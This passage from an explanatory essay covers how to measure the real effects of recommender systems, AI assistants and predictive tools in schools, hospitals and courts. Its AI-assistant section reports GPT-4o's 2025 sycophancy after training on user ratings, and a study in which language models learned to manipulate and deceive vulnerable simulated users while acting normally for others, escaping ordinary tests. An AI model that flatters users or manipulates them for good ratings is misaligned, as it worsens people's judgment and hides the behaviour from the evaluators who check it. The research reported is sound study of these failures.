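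Survey answers depend on how the question is worded. People respond differently when asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when asked whether it would anger others. Many posts get top marks when people are asked if they were "worth your time", because that standard is easy to meet. Companies may also choose a question for the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey gave the company a more acceptable reason to demote posts it already wanted to demote, and was poor independent evidence of what users valued.

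Surveys can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another case, it used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict dislikes, and "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% while the prevalence of what the company called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

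Quality labels give a post the same grade for every reader. The grade may come from paid raters, from a classifier trained on their judgments, or from a rule such as marking down copied posts. Most platforms give quality substantial weight, and workshop participants believed that many such measures increase retention in the long run. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Quality labels can correct for headlines that draw clicks but disappoint readers, though they replace the user's standards with the grader's.

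Neither method has shown much effect on people's lives as a whole. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and those who had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues caution that such tests miss wider effects, for example on what publishers produce.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes a newer survey, in which Meta asked users of a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. Users in 18 countries gave 63,708 answers. Adding the answer to a model that predicted whether a user would return the next day raised its AU-ROC from 0.83 to 0.86, and from 0.63 to 0.70 for users with little history. In a 14-day test, ranking posts with predicted answers increased visits per user by 0.03% and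 reduced "not interested" feedback by 2.6%.

Answers to the "worth your time" question did not improve the same prediction. What people consider worthwhile may therefore be rather different from what brings them back the next day. A company that picks the survey question that best predicts whether users return is still choosing a measure of its own success, even though the answers come from users. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any long-term value to users.

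### When users rate an assistant

Users of AI assistants can rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, too flattering and agreeable. Users posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas, and within days the company began to withdraw the update.

OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

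The tests before the launch had a similar weakness. Users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it. OpenAI later promised to add such tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behaviour problems as reasons to stop a launch even when the A/B results look good.

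Experiments suggest why ratings can't be relied on to catch sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again.

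Rathje, Ye and colleagues found similar effects in political conversations (*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, also 2025). Brief chats with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chats with disagreeable ones did the opposite. People enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and thought they were unbiased.

A developer who trained a model on the ratings from these experiments would have rewarded the answers that made people's judgment worse. The experiments measured attitudes and intentions after short conversations, so they don't show how many people would have apologised a week later. Agreeing with the user isn't always a fault, since the user is sometimes right.

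### When the system changes what people want

A system may also change users' preferences while the platform is trying to measure them. A system trained to maximise approval over a long period can score well by giving people what they want or by making them easier to please.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models could learn to recognise and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. Tests on typical users would therefore have missed the problem. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often it happens with real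 people.

Deciding which changes in preferences are wrong is harder. Suppose a woman values an evening of chess videos at 5 and an evening of political outrage at 1. After a year on a feed that promotes outrage, she values them at 2 and 8. An evening of outrage instead of chess leaves her 4 points worse off by her old preferences and 6 points better off by her new ones. She may sincerely give the feed top marks in a survey at the end of the year, and the result would look like a success.

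Carroll, Foote and colleagues examined this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also from 2024. They compared eight possible standards, including versions of those below.

| Standard for judging the system | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Her preferences at the start | It counts against welcome changes, such as learning to love opera |
| Her preferences at each moment | The system can gain by making her easier to please |
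| Her preferences at the end | The system can gain by shaping the preferences that will judge it |
| The preferences she would have had without the system | Nobody can observe them, and they might have been worse |
| Agreement between her earlier and later selves | The selves may agree on very little, so the system can hardly do anything |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for people's preferences changing. It concludes that each one either allows influence that people may not want or is too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution.

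*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a designer might judge a recommender by the preferences users would have had without it. The researchers trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change under different recommendation policies, then penalised policies that moved preferences far from where they would have drifted on their own. This worked with simulated users, whose preferences the researchers could look up. With real people, a platform would have to infer those preferences from clicks and ratings, which the system may already have influenced.

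## Why can an accurate prediction fail to help the people it is about?

Schools, hospitals and courts mostly use learning systems to predict what will happen to people, not to work out what people want. Some predictions are useful on their own. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rain forecast, which helps someone decide whether to take an umbrella because she already knows that an umbrella will keep her dry. But a school that knows which pupils will probably drop out may not know what would keep them enrolled.

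Institutions use such systems more and more, yet Raji and colleagues call the evidence that they improve people's lives "slim or inconsistent at best".

### From a score to an outcome

A predicted risk affects a pupil only through what somebody does about it:

score → decision → outcome.

| Link | How it can fail | In a school district |
|---|---|---|
| Score | It is wrong for the people it now covers | A model from another state misjudges pupils who change schools often |
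| Score → decision | Staff do what they would have done anyway | The counsellor meets the pupils she already had in mind |
| Decision → outcome | The action doesn't help | Pupils come to the meetings and leave school all the same |

If the number of places on a programme is fixed, a score can only move places from some pupils to others. Let a pupil's benefit be the amount by which a place raises the chance of graduating. Then

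extra graduates = places moved × (average benefit to pupils who gain a place − average benefit to pupils who lose one).

Suppose counsellors used to choose 100 pupils themselves, and with the scores they choose 90 of the same pupils and 10 new ones. A place raises the new pupils' chances of graduating by 15 percentage points, and it would have raised the displaced pupils' chances by 10. The district gains 10 × 0.05, or half a graduate a year. But even if the scores are very accurate, the district gains nothing if the counsellors would have picked the same 100 pupils without them, and it loses graduates if the displaced pupils would have benefited more than the new ones.

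### Choosing by risk or by benefit

In another invented example, a support programme has 100 places and there are two groups of 100 pupils.

| Group | Graduate without help | Graduate with help | Extra graduates if the group gets all the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 32% | 2 |
| B | 60% | 75% | 15 |

A model that predicted risk perfectly would give every place to group A. Of the 200 pupils, 92 would then graduate, compared with 90 with no programme and 105 if group B had the places. Perhaps the pupils in group A have to earn money for their families, and a weekly meeting with a tutor doesn't change that.

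Let *Y* be 1 if a pupil graduates and 0 if not, and let *X* be what the school has on file. The two ways of choosing are

by risk: the pupils with the lowest E[*Y*(0) | *X*]

by benefit: the pupils with the highest E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X*].

A risk model estimates only *Y*(0), the outcome without help, so making the model more accurate can't show that group B would gain more from help. Risk sets an upper limit on benefit, since a pupil with a 97% chance of graduating without help can gain at most 3 percentage points. A school can use risk scores to rule out pupils who have little to gain, but the scores may be a poor guide to which of the remaining pupils would gain most.

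American cities face the same choice when they allocate housing to homeless people. Many adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT after the federal housing department required them to assess need in a standard way. A caseworker spends about an hour asking a client sensitive questions, and the answers produce a vulnerability score. Raji and colleagues say it assesses the chance that the person will return to homelessness within two years without further housing support. That risk doesn't show how much a flat would help one client compared with another. According to Liu and colleagues, the company that developed the questionnaire later announced that cities should phase it out, after evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups.

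Intervening with the people at highest risk can also harm them. Courts sometimes release defendants before trial on condition that they accept supervision, such as a counsellor or an electronic tag. Liu and colleagues note that closer surveillance can lead to more recorded breaches of the conditions, which leaves the defendant worse off.

There are still good arguments for giving the places to group A. Many people think that help should go first to those who are worst off, even if it achieves less. Judged on graduation alone, giving group A the places would be justified only if an extra graduate from group A counted for more than 7.5 times as much as one from group B. But graduation may not be all that matters, as pupils in group A might value a tutor's attention even if they later drop out.

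Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit. Suppose the district ran a trial with 200 pupils from each group and gave help to half of each group. In about 8% of such trials, group A would wrongly appear to benefit more. If the true difference were 5 points instead of 13, this would rise to about 29%. Real programmes have many groups and often no trial, so a school that tries to choose pupils by benefit may end up choosing partly at random.

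The district could also conclude that the programme is wrong for group A and offer those pupils something more intensive. Raji and colleagues recommend checking for this when the people at highest risk gain little. Like Liu and colleagues, they object when institutions decide whether to choose people by risk or by benefit without discussion, by buying a tool that somebody else designed. Neither group of researchers favours one criterion in every case.

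### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system estimates each pupil's chance of graduating on time, using more than 40 facts about pupils in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores, family income and school size. It labels about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. High-school counsellors use the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

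Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared about 215,000 eighth-graders' predicted chances of graduating on time with what happened. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The predicted chances were too low, but they ranked pupils in roughly the right order, with an AU-ROC of 0.80.

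The ranking was less fair between groups. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the predicted chance of graduating was around 35% for white pupils and closer to 60% for non-white pupils. A counsellor working down a statewide list would therefore reach white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the department's cut-off, a method called regression discontinuity design. A pupil counts as high risk if the top of a narrow error range around the prediction falls below 78.5%. Pupils close to the cut-off should be similar apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates there is probably an effect of the label.

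Being labelled high risk rather than moderate risk raised a pupil's chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. Being labelled moderate rather than low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. An effect of 5 points would be valuable, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimates cover only districts that logged in to the system at least once a year, so districts that never looked at the scores can't explain the weak result. But logging in doesn't mean that anyone helped a pupil. The estimates also apply only to pupils close to the cut-offs, so they don't show what Wisconsin would lose by switching the system off.

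Randomised trials of similar systems have been discouraging too. In one that Perdomo and colleagues cite, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states introduced an early warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but about as many suspensions and pupils with low grades. Many had struggled to put the system into practice, and a year may be too short for it to affect grades.

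Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model put at highest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the school-based model. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, but both groups contained many pupils who needed help. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group produces the same number of extra graduates, about 360 in a year group of 65,000.

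That conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups. The individual scores are worth having if help works best for pupils with the lowest chances of graduating, but the school-based list does better if help works best for pupils who are closer to graduating. Perdomo and colleagues had no data on which kinds of help worked for whom, but they find the second possibility plausible because pupils on the school-based list had better attendance and test scores.

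Listing schools instead of pupils also gives a state more possible remedies, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that prediction at this level was "much more actionable". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the pupils who leave without a diploma. But a struggling pupil in a successful school gets overlooked. The researchers warn that the approach works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income and race, and that it may not suit a place like New York City.

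### Data-driven advising at eleven universities

Georgia State University's 7-point gain in graduation came from a randomised trial that also ran at ten other American universities. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, the independent evaluation, covers 10,037 students who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to go to university. Half got an extra adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. These advisers helped students plan their degrees, followed alerts from a data system and contacted students before they asked for help. The other half had only the usual advising. After six years, 70% of each group had graduated.

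At Georgia State, 68% of the students with the extra adviser graduated, compared with 61% of the others (p = 0.018). This could be luck, because with eleven universities there would be about an 18% chance of at least one result this strong even if the programme had no effect anywhere. But there are reasons to consider Georgia State separately. It led the project and ran the programme for six years, while the others stopped after three. The effect there was also significantly larger than at the other universities taken together.

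Almost all of the gain at Georgia State was among Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with the extra adviser and 55% without. For other students, the rates were 69% and 68%. Black students had somewhat more contact with their advisers, which might partly explain the difference, although the alerts did not use race.

In the trial's 2019 survey, students in the programme rated their overall satisfaction with advising at 4.1, compared with 3.7 in the other group. Fewer than 8% of students answered, so the survey may not represent the rest. Even if it does, people can be pleased with a service that doesn't change whether they graduate.

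*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,269 meetings that five advisers at Georgia State held over four years. The advisers logged which of 20 kinds of action they took and sometimes added comments. The researchers compared students with similar ordinary university records. If an adviser's actions still correlated with later grades or enrolment, the adviser might have been using information that was not in the records.

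The five kinds of action that passed this test made up about two-thirds of all the actions taken. The comments suggest the advisers knew, for example, that one student had a health condition and needed classes close together, and that another had no permanent home while their mother looked for somewhere to live. Some actions predicted worse results, probably because advisers took them when a student was already in trouble.

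The test can't prove that the advisers' judgment caused the gain. Students had asked for some of the help themselves, and a student who asks about next term's courses probably already plans to return. The researchers also didn't have the historical risk scores, so they couldn't compare what the advisers knew with the information in the scores.

Spending on advisers may have mattered as much as data. Before the trial, Georgia State had cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300, and in the programme it was about 150. Schechtman and colleagues doubt that a university which buys the software to save on staff would see the same gains.

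### When staff ignore or misuse a score

Advisers can improve on a score by adding their own knowledge, but people don't always combine the two well. Research that Schechtman and colleagues cite found that people often compromise between their own judgment and an algorithm's, so they rely on the algorithm too much when they know something it lacks and too little when they don't. In a laboratory study of criminal risk scores, participants followed the scores selectively, in ways that often amplified existing biases.

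Choosing by estimated benefit doesn't avoid this problem, because even perfect estimates achieve little if nobody acts on them. The employment tool based its suggestions on estimates of which programme would help each jobseeker most, but caseworkers largely ignored those suggestions.

Institutions can pressure staff to follow a score. One American state law, HB463, requires judges to follow a risk tool's recommendation or record a reason for departing from it. Such a rule makes it harder for judges to override a score, whether the score is good or bad.

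### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that can make organs fail. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so an early warning could save lives. Epic, which makes medical records software, offers hospitals a model that warns staff about patients who may have or be developing sepsis.

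Epic reported an AU-ROC of over 0.80 for the first version of its sepsis model. In an independent test published in 2021, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. Alerting on a random 18% of patients would have missed about 82% of cases, so the model was better than chance, but not by enough to rely on. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the AU-ROC across tests, and the lowest result is no better than guessing.

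The first version of Epic's sepsis model used the same formula at every hospital. The second, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own data and uses a standard international definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AU-ROC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but the model still produced many alerts, and only a small proportion were correct.

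Those findings are compatible because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model raises an alert for 40 of them and for 15% of the other 950. Staff then get about 183 alerts, of which about 143 are false. Nurses who find that nearly four out of five alerts are false may respond more slowly or stop responding.

A correct alert can also come too late to help the patient. The second version's inputs include the medicines a patient has received, so in some cases the model may be detecting that doctors already suspect an infection and have begun to treat it. Such an alert still counts as a success in a test of accuracy.

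Other hospitals have reported better results. Liu and colleagues cite sepsis systems that led to more treatment, and a hospital where mortality was lower after it introduced such a system. The mortality result is encouraging because it concerns deaths and not just predictions. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of other changes in the same period, such as new training for nurses or less seriously ill patients.

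### Outcomes that past decisions hide

A court can learn whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. This is an example of the selective labels problem, where records contain outcomes only for people who received certain decisions.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on file. Half have relatives in the courtroom, which the file doesn't mention, and the judge releases only those 50. Five miss their trial, a rate of 10%. If the judge had released the other 50, 15 would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants learns that people with this file have a 10% risk. If the court uses the model and releases all 100, 20 will miss their trial, not the 10 it predicts. Testing the model on more of the court's records wouldn't reveal the error, because those records also show outcomes only for people whom judges chose to release.

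A model can also underestimate a danger when the people in its training records received help, as the pneumonia patients with asthma did in intensive care. It can overestimate a danger when help was introduced after the records were made. If a court starts reminding defendants of their trial dates, for example, a model trained on earlier cases will overestimate how many will miss those dates. Koepke and Robinson, whom Liu and colleagues cite, call such forecasts "zombie predictions".

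One remedy is to predict what would happen under each possible decision, E[*Y*(0) | *X*] and E[*Y*(1) | *X*], instead of pooling everyone's records. This works only if similar people have sometimes received each decision, and if the file includes everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. The courtroom example fails the second condition because the judge saw the relatives, but the file didn't include that information.

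### Predictions that change what they predict

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) describes a prosecutor's office that uses scores to decide which cases to pursue first. Staff interview witnesses and analyse evidence in the cases they pick, so a low-scoring case may collapse partly because nobody worked on it. The model will then appear to have been right.

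Perdomo and other researchers gave a mathematical account of this effect, called performative prediction, in 2020. A simple version uses a single number. Let *p* be the predicted share of a group of pupils who will drop out, and let *r*(*p*) be the share who do drop out when the school acts on that prediction. A prediction *p*\* is performatively stable if

*p*\* = *r*(*p*\*).

At a stable point, a model's predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them, so retraining the model on those outcomes leaves it unchanged.

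Suppose the school gives more help when the predicted risk is higher, so that *r*(*p*) = 0.5 − 0.25*p*. If the model predicts 0.5, only 37.5% of the pupils leave. A team that looked only at accuracy would count this as an error, although the school wanted fewer pupils to leave. When the model is retrained on this result, it predicts 0.375, so the school gives a little less help and 40.6% leave. After a few more rounds, the prediction settles at 0.4.

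Retraining doesn't always make the predictions settle. If help were effective enough that *r*(*p*) = 0.8 − 1.2*p*, the predictions would swing from 0.5 to 0.2, then to 0.56 and 0.13, because after each good year the school would withdraw the help that had produced it.

A stable prediction can also be bad for the people it is about. Imagine that a bank charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk of default, which makes their loans harder to repay. If the predicted risk is *p*, their actual default rate is *r*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.5*p*, so the stable point is 0.2. No test of accuracy could reveal the harm, because 20% of these borrowers would default each year, as predicted. Only 10% would default if the bank treated them as having no risk.

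De Unánue and Sobrino recommend that institutions continually watch how a model and the organisation that uses it affect each other. They think institutions should not aim for a stable point, because staff, rules and populations will keep changing.

### Should institutions decide this way at all?

Liu and colleagues cite *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which disputes the legitimacy of using models built to predict people's futures accurately to make decisions with serious consequences for them. A better model would not by itself answer this objection, which concerns whether accuracy gives an institution a good enough reason to treat someone in a particular way.

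Barabas and others argued in 2018 that risk scores in criminal justice neither explain why people offend nor help to find ways of preventing it. Contact with the justice system can make people more likely to offend, so jailing those with high scores may increase the offending that the scores are meant to reduce. Developers have mostly built tools to predict the harm that people might do, but other researchers have pointed out that the same methods could predict the harm that institutions do to people, such as unusually long prison sentences.

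People usually reply that decisions made without a model have faults too. De Unánue and Sobrino argue that a model has to be better than what the organisation does now, which may be a crude rule, an informal prejudice or nothing. They cite a system for reducing the number of people jailed before trial. Its developers compared it with the court service's existing rule. By their account, the system produced a smaller and more equitable jail population than the rule had.

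Liu and colleagues also think the comparison should include the rules an organisation would otherwise use, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". These rules can be hard to defend. They cite a study which found that the priority categories for housing vouchers mixed concern for people's health with a preference for local residents and old ideas about who deserves help. The categories had no clear connection to any particular housing outcome. De Unánue and Sobrino add that many organisations resist writing down their current practice because seeing it written down is embarrassing.

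This reply is a good answer to critics who compare a model with an ideal decision-maker. It doesn't justify using a model just because it predicts better than a judge or counsellor, since the comparison has to be between the outcomes of the model's decisions and those of the person's. Even that comparison can mislead if other things changed at the same time. Jail populations fell in some places after courts adopted risk scores, but Liu and colleagues warn that wider reforms by prosecutors may have contributed.

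Instead of using a model or keeping its current practice, an institution can offer help to more people. Raji and colleagues cite recent work which finds that making predictions more accurate often improves people's lives less than giving more of them access to help. The school district gained half a graduate when it used its scores to move 10 places to pupils who would benefit more. If it had spent the money on 10 extra places for those same pupils, it would have gained one and a half graduates, and nobody would have lost a place.

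## How is the effect of a deployed system on people measured?

Comparing 10 extra places with 10 moved ones was easy because the example gave each pupil's benefit. In a real district, nobody observes the same pupil's outcome both with a place, *Y*(1), and without one, *Y*(0), so researchers have to estimate the missing outcomes from other people or from another period.

### Which effect?

The effect of a hospital's sepsis alerts is an average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the difference between a person's outcome with the alerts and their outcome under the alternative. The hospital has to specify which people the average covers, what the alternative is, which outcome *Y* records, and when it is recorded. Different choices can give different answers.

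| Choice | Two versions | Why the answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| People | All inpatients, or only those with sepsis | If 50 of 1,000 inpatients have sepsis and alerts save 2 of them, the death rate falls by 0.2 percentage points or by 4 |
| Comparison | No warning system, or the nurses' existing checklist | The checklist may already catch most cases |
| Outcome | Death in hospital, or death anywhere | Patients who go home sooner may die there |
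| Time span | The first month, or the second year | Staff may respond quickly at first and later ignore the alerts |

A seller could truthfully advertise the fall of 4 points, and a manager could mistake it for a promise about all inpatients. Researchers may also be tempted to make these choices after seeing which version looks best. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, recommend that researchers publish a plan before collecting data, which many journals already require for field experiments. They also want researchers to justify their choice of outcome. For instance, projects that send health messages sometimes measure whether people engage with the messages, because improvements in health are harder to measure.

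### Drawing lots

If a hospital switches the alerts on for a random half of its patients, the other half show what would have happened without them. The comparison stays fair only if researchers keep all patients in their assigned groups. If they left out patients whose nurses had ignored the alerts, the remaining patients might have had better care than average, because those nurses may have been the busiest. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone as assigned, called an intention-to-treat analysis. It measures the effect of providing the alerts, which may be much smaller than the effect of acting on them.

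Randomising individuals also assumes that one patient's assignment doesn't affect another patient's outcome, but on a ward it easily might. Suppose 10% of patients would die if nobody had alerts, and 9% of those with alerts die. Nurses who get alerts about half of their patients may start to watch everyone more closely, so that the death rate in the other half falls to 9.4%. The trial then shows a benefit of 0.4 points, which is too small. Or the nurses may hurry to the patients with alerts and neglect the rest, whose death rate rises to 10.5%. The trial then shows a benefit of 1.5 points, although the death rate across the ward has fallen by only 0.25 points.

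Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. The usual remedy is to randomise clusters, such as whole wards, hospitals or schools, so that people who affect each other are in the same group. Wilder and Zhou recommend this when a system serves a whole site and nobody can cleanly limit it to certain individuals. It works only if the clusters have little effect on each other, and a nurse who works at two hospitals may carry habits from one to the other. Researchers can also randomise staff, for example by giving half of the radiologists a program that suggests diagnoses. This method suits a system that advises one professional at a time, but it fails if colleagues discuss their cases.

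Systems that allocate a fixed number of places are especially hard to test, because giving a place to one pupil denies it to another. The ideal trial would compare districts that use scores with districts that don't, but a researcher often has only one district. Wilder and Zhou point to newer methods that use data from a single population to estimate whether an algorithm picks people who benefit more, though these methods need additional assumptions.

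After launching a system, a company can withhold it from a small, randomly chosen percentage of users. This holdout can reveal effects that build up slowly. Facebook, for example, ran a six-month holdout for its "meaningful social interactions" ranking. But the company has to keep the old version running, and interference remains a problem because users with the system can affect those without it.

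When everyone will eventually get a system, an organisation can draw lots to decide the order in which they get it. If four hospitals introduce alerts one at a time, a quarter apart, the hospitals still waiting serve as the comparison. Analysts have to compare hospitals within the same quarter, because more hospitals have alerts in later quarters, and a fall in deaths that is happening everywhere for other reasons could be mistaken for an effect of the alerts. The waiting hospitals also become a worse comparison if they change their routines in preparation. Once the last hospital has introduced alerts, no hospital is left to compare with, so effects that take years to appear will be missing from the result.

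### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether alerts reduce deaths from 10% to 9%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and want at least an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. The number of patients needed in each group is then about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²,

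where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 to the 80% power, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two death rates. With 0.10 and 0.09, *n* is about 13,500, or 14,000 if the researchers expect to lose track of a few patients. Because the difference is squared, smaller effects quickly become very expensive to detect. A fall from 10% to 9.5% would need about 55,000 patients per group.

Randomising hospitals instead of patients raises the number again, because patients in the same hospital share doctors and routines and so tell us less than the same number of unrelated patients. The multiplier is

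1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 500 patients per hospital and ρ at only 0.01, the trial needs six times as many patients, or about 160 hospitals in each group.

This is why so many trials measure a more immediate outcome. Researchers would need only about 1,560 patients per group to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of patients who get antibiotics within three hours. But faster treatment is a surrogate for survival, and the trial can't show how many lives faster treatment saves. Small pilot tests are useful for finding practical problems, such as alerts that go to the wrong screen, but Wilder and Zhou advise against using them to make claims about effectiveness.

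### Comparisons without a lottery

A score cut-off can substitute for a lottery, as in the regression discontinuity study of Wisconsin's early warning system. This design fails if someone can influence which side of the cut-off a person falls on. For example, a doctor who wants a patient to get extra care might record one more diagnosis to lift the score over the cut-off. Patients just above it would then be more likely to have determined doctors. The design also fails if another programme uses the same cut-off.

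When there is no cut-off, organisations often compare results before and after a launch. In this invented example, a hospital introduces alerts at the start of year 4.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with alerts from year 4: deaths among sepsis patients | 24% | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Similar hospital without alerts | 24% | 22% | 20% | 18% |

In a before-and-after comparison, the alerts appear to have lowered the death rate by 1 point. But the rate had already been falling by 2 points a year, and would have reached 18% in year 4 if that had continued. An interrupted time series compares the actual rate with this earlier trend, and by that measure the alerts seem to have raised the death rate by 1 point. Wilder and Zhou illustrate the same reversal and ask researchers to report at least the trend before the launch. The method assumes that the trend would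 have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time.

The second hospital helps to check this. Deaths fell by 2 points there and by 1 point in the first hospital, so a difference-in-differences estimate also puts the effect at 1 extra point. This estimate assumes that deaths in the two hospitals would have followed parallel trends without the alerts. It would be misleading if, for instance, the second hospital had hired more nurses that year.

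Sepsis alerts can also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. If 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis diagnosis die, the death rate is 20%. Suppose alerts lead doctors to diagnose another 25 mild cases, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The rate drops to 16%, though the same 20 people have died. Counting deaths among all inpatients would avoid this error, but any effect of the alerts on deaths would be harder to detect.

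### Mammograms in Sweden

Some trials of AI systems have been large enough to measure what happens to patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one radiologist read the rest. The program also helped the radiologists look for cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the program cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

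The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before a woman's next screening or within two years of her last one. Because the AI saved so much work, the researchers asked whether it left women any worse off. They decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% above the control group's.

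*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening passed the test. But the interval includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore overstates the result when it says that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. By the formula above, detecting a true fall of that size with 80% probability would take nearly 590,000 women in each group.

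The evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers is stronger. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could narrowly be due to chance. A later analysis found 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. False alarms were equally rare in both groups.

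Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. It therefore rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers don't fall. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would apparently have been found at a later screening or would never have troubled the woman. Finding a cancer of the second kind harms her, because she is treated unnecessarily.

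*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more hopeful. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel interprets as a sign of real benefit. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though Gommers and colleagues report this only descriptively. Earlier detection may well save lives, but finding out would require tracking deaths for many more years.

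The result also depends on what the AI was compared with. In Sweden, two radiologists already read each mammogram, so the trial can't show what AI would add where only one does.

### Experiments on feeds

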